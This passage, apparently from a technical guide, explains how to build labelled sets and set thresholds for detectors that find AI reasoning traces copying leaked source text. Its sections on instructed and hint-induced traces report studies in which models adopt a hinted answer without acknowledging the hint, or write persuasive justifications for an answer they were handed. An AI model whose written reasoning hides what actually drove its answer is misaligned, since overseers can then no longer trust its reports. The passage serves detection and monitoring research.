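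Reasoning traces are repetitive. A model may write "14 × 12 = 168" when it first calculates the product and again each time it checks, so an auditor who calculates p-values from a formula should count each distinct n-gram once. The rank p-value already accounts for repetition, provided that the baseline traces repeat themselves as much as the exposed ones do. If traces in one arm often get stuck in loops, the auditor should remove repeats from both arms before scoring.

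The auditor can also use baseline traces to measure the realised false-positive rate. The auditor sets aside several traces from each problem, scores them as if they were exposed traces, and counts how many the detector flags. Confirming a low rate takes many traces. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the detector should flag about one of 1,000 independent held-out traces. Even if it flags none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

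## Building labelled sets of copied and independent traces

Held-out baseline traces show how often a detector raises false alarms. To measure how many copies the detector catches, the auditor also needs traces that the model definitely copied, which are harder to obtain. The auditor cannot label every exposed trace as copied, since the model may have ignored the source text.

Generating traces with and without the source text does not settle the question for any single trace. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, met the same difficulty with medical diagnoses. They had models diagnose patients with and without a detail such as the patient's sex in the prompt. If a model reaches the correct diagnosis at rate p₁ with the detail and at rate p₀ without it, then

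share of correct diagnoses influenced by the detail ≥ (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

In cases that the model could answer correctly only after reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses. Bürger and colleagues could not tell which ones, because the model might have reached any one of them without that detail.

The formula does show an auditor how far to trust labels in bulk. The table gives invented scores for the pencil problem.

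| Matching lines | Exposed traces out of 100 | Baseline traces out of 100 | Minimum share due to the source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 3 | 96% |
| 3 | 15 | 60 | 0% |
| 2 or fewer | 5 | 37 | 0% |

An auditor who labels all 80 four-line matches as copied will mislabel at most about three. The comparison gives no such guarantee for the 15 exposed traces with three matching lines, because that score is more common without the source text. The calculation assumes that seeing the solution does not make independent four-line matches more likely, which could be false if the model adopts the solution's tidy layout.

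### Three labels

| Label | Meaning | Pencil example |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The trace reproduces wording or values because they were in the prompt | The model transcribes "14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total" |
| Reliant but reworded | The source text influenced the trace, but the trace repeats none of its wording and only those values that the method requires | The model drops a wrong route because it can see that the result must be 21 |
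| Independent | The source text had no effect on the trace | The model never saw the solution |

Reworded traces need their own label, between copied and independent, because an overlap score can only find copied traces. If the auditor counts reworded traces as copied, recall will look poor even when the detector catches every transcription. If the auditor counts them as independent, the detector's failure to flag them will be scored as correct, even though they depended on the source text.

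Because copying can be partial, it is best to label line by line and call the whole trace copied if any line is.

Only baseline traces on problems whose solutions the model has not memorised should be labelled independent. Bürger and colleagues warn that, except in special cases, experiments with and without a detail do not show which responses the detail left unaffected. An exposed trace with a low overlap score should therefore not be labelled independent, since the model may have relied on the source text and reworded it.

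Some traces will remain uncertain. The auditor should give them their own label, leave them out when tuning the detector, and test it by counting them first as copied and then as independent. Suppose a detector flags 100 traces, of which 70 are copied, 10 are independent and 20 are uncertain. Its precision is between 70% and 90%. Dropping the uncertain traces would give a single figure of 88%, which looks more exact than it is. It would also probably make the test easier, since traces that people find hard to label are likely to be hard for the detector too.

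### Instructions and hints

The easiest way to get positives is to give the model an answer and tell it to justify it. Another is to give a hint and keep the cases where a wrong answer changes to the hinted one. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tried both in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and compared the results with human labels. They studied unfaithful reasoning, where the written steps did not produce the answer. This is closer to source reliance than to copying, and their models saw only a final answer, so there was little wording to copy. However, the problems they found with the labels also apply to copying.

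For the instructed set, Angdembay and colleagues had a model solve mathematical problems step by step and kept the correct traces as genuine. They then gave the same model the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" leading to it. Both kinds of trace end in the right answer, and the detector was not given the instruction.

For the hint-induced set, they first gave the model each problem without a hint and kept correct traces as genuine. When the model was wrong, they asked again and added the hint "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm not sure". They kept the new trace as a positive if the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. This gave 185 positives and 428 genuine traces for Llama-3.1-8B, and 70 and 464 for Qwen2.5-7B.

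The detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Angdembay and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, while a score well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negatives above positives. In the table of invented pencil scores, a random exposed trace scores higher than a random baseline trace about 90% of the time, so the number of matching lines has an AUROC of about 0.90.

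The human labels came from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which annotators marked traces as faithful or unfaithful. The next table shows how probes trained on each constructed set performed for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test traces | Probe trained on instructed traces | Probe trained on hint-induced traces |
|---|---|---|
| New traces of the same kind | 0.739 | 0.752 |
| Human-labelled, wrong answers | 0.431 | 0.616 |
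| Human-labelled, right answers | 0.557 | 0.555 |

The first row comes from the model's best layer, while the other two average over all layers, so the drop from the first row to the others is partly an artefact of this difference. Of the results on human-labelled traces, only 0.616 is clearly different from chance. A probe trained on one constructed set and tested on the other scored between 0.61 and 0.65.

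Strong test results on an instructed set can therefore be a poor guide to traces written without the instruction. Across seven models, the instructed probes scored from 0.558 to 0.809 on new instructed traces, with Qwen2.5-7B the highest. The probes did not reliably pick out the traces that people had marked as unfaithful for either Llama or Qwen. One likely reason is that a model asked for convincing reasoning writes persuasively, and the probe learns to recognise that style. The instruction also does not force the model to use the answer, and on an easy problem the model may solve it again instead.

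Hint-induced labels have a different weakness. Angdembay and colleagues sampled each trace at random, so a model that was wrong once might have been right on a second try without the hint. When they asked again without it, Llama solved 59% of the problems behind its 185 positives. Even if the hint always produced the right answer on those problems, the formula of Bürger and colleagues would show only that the hint influenced at least 41% of the positives. The true share may be higher, but the switch from a wrong answer to a right one is not enough to establish that.

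Requiring repeated failures removes some of this noise. Llama failed two further attempts without the hint on 47 of its 185 problems, and Qwen did so on 20 of its 70. The probes separated positives from genuine traces better on these subsets, with AUROCs of 0.818 and 0.837, as expected if the labels were cleaner. However, this requirement discards about three quarters of the positives. Hinting at a wrong answer also reduces the noise, because the model is unlikely to reach that answer unaided.

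The two halves of the hint-induced set also come from different problems, since the genuine traces are from problems the model solved and the positives are from problems it failed. A standard test of faithfulness deletes each step of a trace in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the model used its steps. On the hint-induced sets, the test had AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, so it tended to rate the hint-induced traces as more faithful than the genuine ones. The difference in problems probably explains this. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem will recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a model that needed the hint will not.

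The better result for hint-induced traces depends on the model and the type of question. With Qwen, the probe trained on mathematical hints did no better than chance on the human-labelled traces. When Angdembay and colleagues built the hint-induced sets from logic questions instead, Qwen's probe scored 0.553 on wrong answers, slightly above chance, and Llama's no longer worked. An auditor should therefore test any constructed set against at least a small sample of traces from the collection being audited.

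### Planted markers and pasted text

A planted marker is a string or equation that the auditor adds to the source text because a model would almost never write it on its own. On the pencil problem, the auditor could add "17 × 3 − 30 = 21". The equation is true and ends in the right answer, but dividing pencils among classrooms gives no reason to write it. If it appears in a trace, the model almost certainly copied it.

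Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, used such a marker to check whether models admit to having seen a hint. They mainly studied models that settle on an answer early and then defend it for the rest of the trace. In one test, they added misleading hints to mathematical problems, some of them synthetic equations, and used a program to search the traces for seven groups of patterns. One group matched the full equation word for word, which they reasoned a model would not produce unaided. Others matched words such as "professor" or phrases such as "the provided answer".

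Gai and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen traces that the program had flagged and found a precision above 95%. That figure covers all the pattern groups together, not just the equations. The sample is also so small that, even with no errors, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 94%. Because the check covered only flagged traces, it can't be used to estimate how many the program missed.

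Markers give very clean positives but poor negatives. A model can copy "14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total" and leave out the odd equation, so a trace without the marker is uncertain rather than independent. The marker may also change how the model treats the source text, since a model that finds an irrelevant equation in a solution may stop relying on the rest of it or quote the equation only to reject it. Such a quotation is still copying, even though the model did not use the equation to reach its answer.

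The auditor should confirm that the marker never appears in baseline traces, then delete it from both the traces and the source text before tuning the detector. Otherwise the detector will learn to find markers, which the real collection does not contain. The auditor should also check line by line what else the model copied, because a trace that reproduced the marker may contain nothing else from the source text.

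The auditor can also paste lines from the source text into baseline traces. The auditor then knows which lines are copies and can make thousands of examples with little effort. Researchers built collections for plagiarism detection this way. The one for a 2009 competition included passages that software had disguised by moving words around or substituting related ones. Clough and Stevenson (2011), in *Developing a corpus of plagiarised short answers*, doubted that such edits resemble those students make.

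Lines pasted into a reasoning trace fit badly. The baseline trace may already contain "14 × 12 = 168", so the edited trace repeats the multiplication. A model that copies a line continues from it, but the text after a pasted line was written without it. A detector could learn to spot these breaks and repetitions instead of copying. To prevent this, the auditor can also paste lines into the independent traces, taking them from other baseline traces on the same problem. Both groups then contain breaks and repetition, but only the copied traces contain text from the source.

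### Human and model judges

An auditor cannot plant anything in traces that already exist, so someone has to read them to label them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) shows how much the labels can depend on the judge. Young gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Young then used two methods to judge whether the trace in each case acknowledged the hint.

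One method was a pipeline that first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes. It counted any match as an acknowledgement and sent the rest of the traces to a panel of three language models. The other method used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint instead of just mentioning it. The pipeline counted acknowledgements in 82.6% of cases and the single judge in 69.7%.

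| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

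The gap is widest for the professor hints. Young cites a Cohen's kappa as low as 0.06 for them, where 0 means two classifiers agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under the single judge, with 68.3%.

Young did not check either method against hand-made labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. In an audit, a judge should decide separately whether the model copied the source text, using repeated wording as evidence, and whether it relied on that text. The label "uncertain" should be available for both questions.

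Human labels can also be misdocumented or change between versions. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation of FaithCoT-Bench had mixed up its label codes, so that the codes listed for wrong answers marked right ones. The maintainers have since corrected this. The labels also changed between versions, and the number of correct but unfaithful traces fell from 185 to 107. Reading a few traces under each label would reveal mixed-up codes. To account for changes in the labels, the auditor can record which version each result used.

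A model judge's accuracy may depend on whether a trace reaches the right answer. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the human-labelled traces from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness, without seeing the correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.830 on traces with right answers and 0.679 on traces with wrong ones. If wrong answers are common in a collection, such a judge would add a lot of noise to the labels.

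The auditor should never use one detector's scores as the labels for testing another. Angdembay and colleagues describe a measure that correlated at 0.87 with the step-deletion test but did no better than chance against the human labels. An auditor who had used the step-deletion scores as labels would have thought the measure worked.

### Graded copying by hand

Clough and Stevenson asked students to simulate plagiarism because real examples are hard to collect. Plagiarists hide what they do and are unlikely to let anyone publish it. Nineteen computer science students at the University of Sheffield each answered the same five questions, on topics such as inheritance in programming, in 200 to 300 words. The source text for each question was a Wikipedia article. Each student wrote three copied answers, each of a different kind, and two independent ones. Which questions were copied, and in which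 way, varied between students.

| Kind of answer | Instructions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near copy | Cut and paste from the article | 19 |
| Light revision | Change words and grammar, but keep roughly the same order | 19 |
| Heavy revision | Keep the meaning, but use different words and structure | 19 |
| Independent | Study lecture notes or a textbook, and do not look at Wikipedia | 38 |

They scored each answer by the share of its n-grams that appeared in the article, for n from 1 to 5, and by the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the answer. A simple statistical classifier then combined the scores. It put 80% of the answers in the correct one of the four groups, and most of its mistakes were between light and heavy revision. With only two groups, copied and independent, it classified 90 of the 95 answers correctly (94.7%), compared with 60% if every answer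 had been labelled copied.

The 94.7% figure is probably too optimistic for real plagiarism. The students copied because someone told them to, and five of the 19 belonged to a group working on plagiarism detection. With only five questions, answers to the same question must have appeared in both the training and test data, unless Clough and Stevenson kept them apart. A 200-word definition also leaves far more freedom of wording than an arithmetic problem does.

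The design is still a good model for reasoning traces because it shows which degree of rewriting causes a detector to miss a copy. The next table applies it to the shortened pencil solution and gives coverage at L = 5.

| Kind of trace | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total. 168 ÷ 8 = 21. So each classroom gets 21 pencils. | 1.00 |
| Light revision | 14 × 12 = 168 pencils altogether. 168 ÷ 8 = 21. Every classroom receives 21 pencils. | 0.61 |
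| Heavy revision | Twelve pencils in each of 14 boxes makes 168. Sharing them among 8 classrooms gives 21. | 0 |
| Independent | There are 14 × 12 = 168 pencils. For 8 classrooms, 168 ÷ 8 = 21, so each one gets 21 pencils. | 0.61 |

The lightly revised copy and the independent trace have the same coverage score, so no threshold can separate them. The heavy revision, which belongs under "reliant but reworded", scores below both. A labelled set that contained only near copies would not have revealed either result.

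An auditor could have a model write the three kinds of copy, though these would be instructed examples with the weaknesses described above. Using many grades is also unwise, because participants in Clough and Stevenson's pilot study could not tell finer distinctions apart. In the final corpus, the amount of rewriting still depended largely on the student.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an independent trace that uses the same method as the source text. If the reference solution multiplies 14 by 12 and then divides by 8, a baseline trace that does the same is a hard negative, and one that first divides 14 by 8 to get 1.75 boxes per classroom is an easy negative. Traces on other problems are even easier, and a detector will look much better than it is if they are the only negatives it is tested on.

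In the invented pencil scores, 63 of the 100 baseline traces match three or four lines. The number of matching lines has an AUROC of about 0.90 when the exposed traces are compared with all 100 baseline traces, but 0.85 when the same exposed traces are compared with only those 63. The detector is the same in both comparisons.

The auditor should choose hard negatives by reading the method, not by picking the highest overlap scores, because a set chosen by score will make every overlap detector look bad. Hard negatives are useful for comparing detectors and finding out what confuses them, but the auditor needs baseline traces in their natural proportions to estimate the false positive rate. Precision measured on a set with equal numbers of copied and independent traces must also be corrected for prevalence before it is applied to a collection where copying is rare.

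### Splitting by problem

All the traces on one problem should go either into the data for tuning the detector or into the data for testing it. If the auditor has 40 traces on the pencil problem, most of them copied, and divides them at random, a classifier that uses the words of the trace may learn that "168 pencils" usually means copying. It will then do well on the pencil traces in the test data and fail on problems that were not in the tuning data. Reworded versions of a problem, and problems that share a source text, should stay together for the same reason. Angdembay and colleagues kept each problem's traces together when they retested their instructed set.

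Splitting by problem does not help if the labels themselves go with a type of problem. Suppose that 90% of the copied traces in a labelled set are on hard problems, but only 20% of the independent ones are. A program that calls every trace on a hard problem copied, without reading any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.85:

0.9 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.85

The first term is the chance that the copied trace is on a hard problem and the independent one is on an easy problem. The second is half the chance that both are on hard problems or both are on easy ones. The program would do equally well on unseen problems, because difficulty predicts the label there too, but it would do no better than chance when comparing two traces from the same problem.

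The remedy is to include copied and independent traces for every problem, in the same proportion, so that knowing the problem reveals nothing about the label. The auditor should also calculate AUROC within problems, by comparing each copied trace only with independent traces on the same problem and averaging the results. A hint-induced set cannot include both kinds of trace for each problem if it takes positives only from problems the model failed and negatives only from problems it solved, as Angdembay and colleagues' set does.

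### Source-blind checks

Even within one problem, copied and independent traces may differ in ways unrelated to the source text's wording. Traces from exposed prompts may be shorter or tidier, or begin with a phrase that echoes an instruction. The auditor can check for such differences by training a classifier on the traces without giving it the source text. If the classifier separates the two groups about as well as the copy detector does, the detector's result is not good evidence that it finds copying.

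Angdembay and colleagues ran several checks of this sort on their hint-induced sets.

| What the classifier saw | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| The text, through a separate language model | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| The model's activations on the question and trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |

The probe outperforms the best of the simpler classifiers by only about 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Without this comparison, the probes' scores of 0.752 and 0.835 would look much more impressive. But the question-only classifier did not transfer to the human-labelled traces, where it averaged 0.413 for Llama, compared with 0.616 for the full probe. Question difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's result on those traces.

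The human-labelled traces also had a confounder, answer correctness. Whether the answer was wrong predicted unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as every automatic measure that Angdembay and colleagues tested except the GPT-4o-mini judge, which reached 0.782 on the full set. In an audit of copying, wrong answers could instead predict independence, because models that can see the solution seldom get the answer wrong. A classifier could then do well by labelling every trace with a wrong answer independent. Comparing only traces with correct answers removes that shortcut.

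A source-blind classifier can beat chance even on a sound labelled set, because copying can leave signs that a reader would notice without the source, such as a sudden change of notation halfway through a trace. The auditor can read the traces that the classifier classifies with the highest confidence. If they stand out because of length or a stock opening, the auditor should match the copied and independent traces on that feature and test again.

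The auditor can run a simpler check, without a new classifier, by scoring every trace against the solution to a different problem. For example, a copied trace for a problem about pencils should overlap with the solution to a problem about apples no more than an independent trace for the pencil problem does. If the copied traces still score higher, some of the difference the detector finds comes from length, layout or notation rather than from the pencil solution.

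## Setting the threshold by precision and recall

An auditor with a labelled set and a set of baseline traces can measure how a detector performs at any threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate, F, but also lowers recall, R, because some copies score no higher than an unusual independent trace. The table shows this with invented rates for three thresholds on the rank p-value. In the balanced set, half of the traces are copies.

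| Flag if p is at most | F | R | Precision, balanced set | Precision, 2% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

All three thresholds look excellent on the balanced set, but in a collection where only 2% of the traces are copies, the loosest one raises nearly three false alarms for every copy it catches.

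### Precision at a given prevalence

Suppose a collection has N traces and a prevalence of π. It contains πN copies, and the detector flags πRN of them. It also contains (1 − π)N independent traces, and the detector flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the copies' share of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = πR ÷ [πR + (1 − π)F]

With R = 0.80 and F = 0.01, precision on a balanced set is 0.400 ÷ 0.405, or 0.99. At 2% prevalence it is 0.0160 ÷ (0.0160 + 0.0098), or 0.62. If a better overlap score reduced F to 0.001 and kept recall at 0.80, precision at 2% prevalence would rise to 0.94. A stricter threshold on the same score lowers recall somewhat, so the precision in the table is 0.92.

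The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [R ÷ F]

At 2% prevalence, the odds that a trace is a copy start at 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by R/F, the recall divided by the false positive rate. Here R/F is 80, so the odds become 80 to 49. To reach 95% precision at the same prevalence and 80% recall, the auditor needs F to be below 0.0009. Setting such a threshold would require more than 999 baseline traces.

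A stricter threshold raises precision only if it raises R/F, the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector uses raw scores, and its false alarms all come from problems with one obvious solution, where independent traces score close to the maximum. Tightening the threshold might then lose half the detected copies and keep every false alarm. At 2% prevalence, precision would fall from 62% to 45%.

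Low prevalence had this effect when Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, checked training data for leaks. They trained models to propose research ideas from a list of earlier papers. In one version of the training, the model wrote example proposals with notes in its prompt. The notes explained how a published paper had built on the earlier ones and listed criteria for a good proposal. A proposal leaked if it quoted or referred to these notes, which the model would not have when it was later used. Chen and colleagues searched for telltale phrases such as "according to the criteria" and read the outputs by hand.

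With a plain prompt, all 50 outputs leaked. Another 300 outputs were then generated using six ways of preventing leaks, 50 with each. The detector flagged only 7 of these 300, and 4 of the 7 were false alarms in which the model had used "criterion" as an ordinary academic word. Precision was therefore 3/7, or 43%, even though only about 1.3% of the clean outputs caused a false alarm. Seven flags are too few to estimate precision well, but it was low because only 1% of the outputs leaked, so even a small false positive rate produced most of the flags. The same rate does no harm when every output leaks, because there are no clean outputs to flag.

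Improving the score can raise precision with less loss of recall than tightening the threshold. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, built a detector for news articles that share long stretches of text with an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 pairs that the detector linked, 123 (82%) were real cases of shared or copied material. All 27 false matches came from boilerplate, such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the detector still linked 116 of the real pairs and only 3 of the false ones. Precision rose to 97%, while the detector missed 7 real pairs it had previously linked. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and largely agreed with them.

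### What paired traces show without labels

The precision formula requires prevalence and recall, which the auditor may not know. Comparing exposed and baseline traces gives a lower limit on precision without either. Let E be the share of exposed traces that pass the threshold, and F the share of baseline traces that do.

About a share F of the exposed traces would have passed without the source text, so the formula that Bürger and colleagues applied to diagnoses gives this limit:

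share that owe their flag to the source text ≥ (E − F) ÷ E = 1 − F/E

With E = 0.25 and F = 0.01, the limit is 0.96. Out of 1,000 exposed traces, the detector flags 250, and about 10 of those would have been flagged even without exposure to the source text.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of F. If 10 of 1,000 baseline traces pass, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, which would lower the limit to 0.93.

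The source text can cause a trace to be flagged even if the trace isn't a copy. The auditor can therefore treat the limit as a limit on precision only by assuming that exposed traces that aren't copies score like baseline traces. Under that assumption, the detector mistakenly flags a share (1 − π)F of the exposed traces, so precision is 1 − (1 − π)F/E, slightly better than the limit.

This assumption fails if seeing the source text steers a model towards its method. Suppose that one baseline trace in ten uses the reference solution's method, that one in ten of those passes the threshold, and that no other baseline trace passes. F is then 1%. Now suppose that every model shown the solution adopts its method, even when it writes all the steps itself. Then 10% of the exposed traces that copied nothing will pass, ten times the baseline rate.

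If E is still 0.25 and recall is 0.80, copies make up about 21% of the exposed traces and 69% of the flagged ones. The limit of 0.96 still holds for source reliance, because the solution did cause nearly all the flags, but it is badly wrong for copying.

An auditor can detect the problem with a baseline of traces written with an abstract hint about the method. If 10% of these traces pass, the auditor can use 0.10 in place of F. The limit then falls to 0.60, which is safe because it is below the true precision of 0.69. This works only if the hint steers the model as strongly as the full solution does and leaks none of the solution's wording.

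### Estimating prevalence

The share of exposed traces that pass the threshold is made up of copies and false alarms, so E = πR + (1 − π)F. Solving for prevalence gives

π = (E − F) ÷ (R − F)

With E = 0.25, F = 0.01 and R = 0.80, this is 0.24 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.30. The detector flags 25% of the traces, but about 30% are copies, because the copies it misses outnumber its false alarms.

If the auditor has no estimate of recall, setting R to 1 gives the lowest possible prevalence, 0.24 here, because any lower recall means more copies. This minimum relies on the same assumption about exposed traces that did not copy. In the steering example, the estimate would be 0.30 although the true prevalence is 0.21.

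The auditor can repeat the calculation at several thresholds. If the three thresholds in the first table flag 31%, 25% and 18% of the exposed traces, the estimates are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30. If the estimates differed by more than chance would explain, at least one of the rates would be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rates are right, because an error that changed recall by the same factor at all three thresholds would go unnoticed.

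Recall is usually the least certain of the three rates because it depends on what kind of copies the labelled set contains. Metales and colleagues also built a detector for reworded news articles, which flags the later of two articles if few of its names, numbers and quotations are missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of the articles that a language model had reworded, but only 17% of 63 articles that journalists had written from the same source as another article.

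Suppose a detector with those recalls flags 10% of a collection and has an F of 1%. Prevalence is 10% if the copies resemble the model's rewrites, but 56% if they resemble the journalists' articles. The auditor should therefore read some flagged and unflagged traces before estimating prevalence, to see which kind of copying the collection contains.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

An auditor can also choose the share of false alarms to tolerate and let the data determine the threshold. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged traces, counting it as zero if nothing is flagged. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe how to control it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m traces and a tolerated rate of α, the steps are:

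1. Calculate a p-value for each trace and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Give the kth smallest p-value a limit of αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag the k traces with the smallest p-values.

Suppose an auditor tests ten traces and tolerates a rate of 10%. The five largest p-values are all 0.24 or more, and the table lists the other five.

| k | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
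|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.05 | No |

The largest k within its limit is 4, so the auditor flags four traces, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit.

The procedure is closely related to the limit 1 − F/E, because it finds the loosest p-value cut-off that keeps F/E within the tolerated rate, using the cut-off itself as F. The fourth trace sets the cut-off at 0.04, and at most 4% of independent traces have a p-value that low, so F is 0.04. The auditor flags 4 of the 10 traces, so E is 0.40 and F/E is 0.10.

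The original guarantee was for independent p-values, but p-values that share one set of baseline traces are dependent. Bates and colleagues show that, with n baseline traces, the p-values of any two independent traces have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). With 1,000 baseline traces, the correlation is only about 0.001, but it affects every pair, which is why Fisher's method gives too many false alarms.

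When one independent trace has a larger p-value, the others tend to have larger ones too. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below (1 − π)α under this kind of dependence. Their proof assumes that traces are drawn independently, but traces pooled from a few problems are not. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of baseline traces, unless the auditor uses the corrected p-values.

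The factor (1 − π) makes the procedure cautious when copying is common. If 30% of the traces are copies and α is 10%, the actual rate is at most 7%. Storey's correction uses the larger p-values to estimate the share of independent traces:

estimated independent share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) ÷ [m × (1 − λ)]

Few copies should have a p-value above 0.5, but about half of the independent traces will. If 350 of 1,000 traces have p-values above 0.5, Storey's correction with λ = 0.5 gives an estimated independent share of 351/500, or 0.70. The auditor can then run the procedure with α = 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, and still expect at most 10% false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the correction works with these p-values, although it can fail with other positively dependent ones. It also gives a second estimate of prevalence, about 0.30, which doesn't require recall.

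An auditor needs more baseline traces when copying is rare. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 traces with α = 0.05. If 100 of them outscore every baseline trace, the p-value limit for the 100th is 0.005, and 199 baseline traces are enough to flag all 100. If only 10 do, the limit for the 10th is 0.0005, and flagging all 10 takes 1,999 baseline traces.

### How many traces a threshold needs

If a detector flags none of 300 independent traces, its false positive rate is probably below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no flags would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, no flags in n traces gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the false positive rate.

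| Independent traces, none flagged | Upper limit on F |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the detector raises no false alarms on 300 traces, F could still be 1%, the rate that gave a precision of only 62% at 2% prevalence. To be confident of a precision above 90% at that prevalence and 80% recall, the auditor needs about 1,650 independent traces without a false alarm.

Small samples leave the false-positive rate uncertain in published tests. When Metales and colleagues first tested their detector for reworded articles, they confirmed only 11 pairs as independent reports of the same event. The detector flagged none of them, but its true false-positive rate could have been as high as 26%. They then labelled a larger set, in which the detector flagged 1 of 100 independent pairs, which lowered the upper limit to about 5%.

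Estimating recall also requires a reasonable sample, though a smaller one. If a detector catches 80 of 100 copied traces, its true recall is probably between 71% and 87%. At an F of 1% and 2% prevalence, precision is then between 59% and 64%. Doubling F to 2% would reduce precision to 45% at 80% recall. When copying is rare, it is therefore better to spend a limited budget on more independent traces than on more copies.

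### Choosing on one split and testing on another

An auditor who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one will overestimate how well it works. Suppose that 50 versions of a detector all have a true false positive rate of 1%, and the auditor tests each on its own set of 300 independent traces. The chance that at least one version raises no false alarms is about 92%, and picking that version would give an estimate of zero for F. If the auditor used the same 300 traces for every version, the results would be more alike and the overestimate would be smaller, but not zero.

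The remedy is to choose the score, its settings and the threshold on one part of the labelled set, then test them once on another part with different problems. If the auditor changes the threshold after seeing the test result, the test set becomes tuning data, and a fair test needs new traces. Metales and colleagues fixed the threshold of their second detector before its first run, and labelled the larger set afterwards without seeing the detector's scores.

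For false positives, the auditor can instead use an upper limit on F from Bates and colleagues. It holds at every threshold at once, so the auditor can choose a threshold after seeing the baseline scores. If 24 of 1,000 baseline traces pass, this limit is 3.8% with 90% confidence, compared with about 3.1% for a single threshold fixed in advance. The method covers only the choice of threshold, so an auditor who has also compared different scores still needs a separate test set.

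### When to recalibrate

The threshold depends on how much unexposed traces overlap with the source text, which varies with the model, the prompt and the length of the traces. Peng and colleagues found that word overlap grows with length in exposed traces. If it grows as fast in unexposed ones, an update that makes traces 500 tokens longer would add 5.5 points of overlap, nearly doubling their average for unexposed traces.

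A modest shift in baseline coverage can make a threshold much less precise. Suppose baseline coverage is normally distributed with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the auditor sets the threshold at 0.316 so that F is 1%. If a new model's mean is 0.25, F rises to about 9%. At 2% prevalence, precision could then be no higher than 18%, even if the detector caught every copy.

The auditor can check an old threshold by generating 300 new baseline traces, preferably from many different problems. At an F of 1%, the detector should flag about three of them, and the chance of ten or more flags is about 0.1%. At 9%, it would flag about 28. If the number of flags drops, the threshold has become too strict and is probably missing copies. The auditor cannot measure a change in recall from new baseline traces, so some new copied traces are also needed after the model or prompt changes.

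### Matching the threshold to the purpose

A developer who filters training data can usually tolerate false alarms, because losing some sound traces does little harm if there are plenty. The next table applies the thresholds from the first table to 10,000 traces, of which 200 are copies.

| Flag if p is at most | Copies removed | Independent traces removed | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 180 | 490 | 20 |
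| 0.01 | 160 | 98 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 120 | 10 | 80 |

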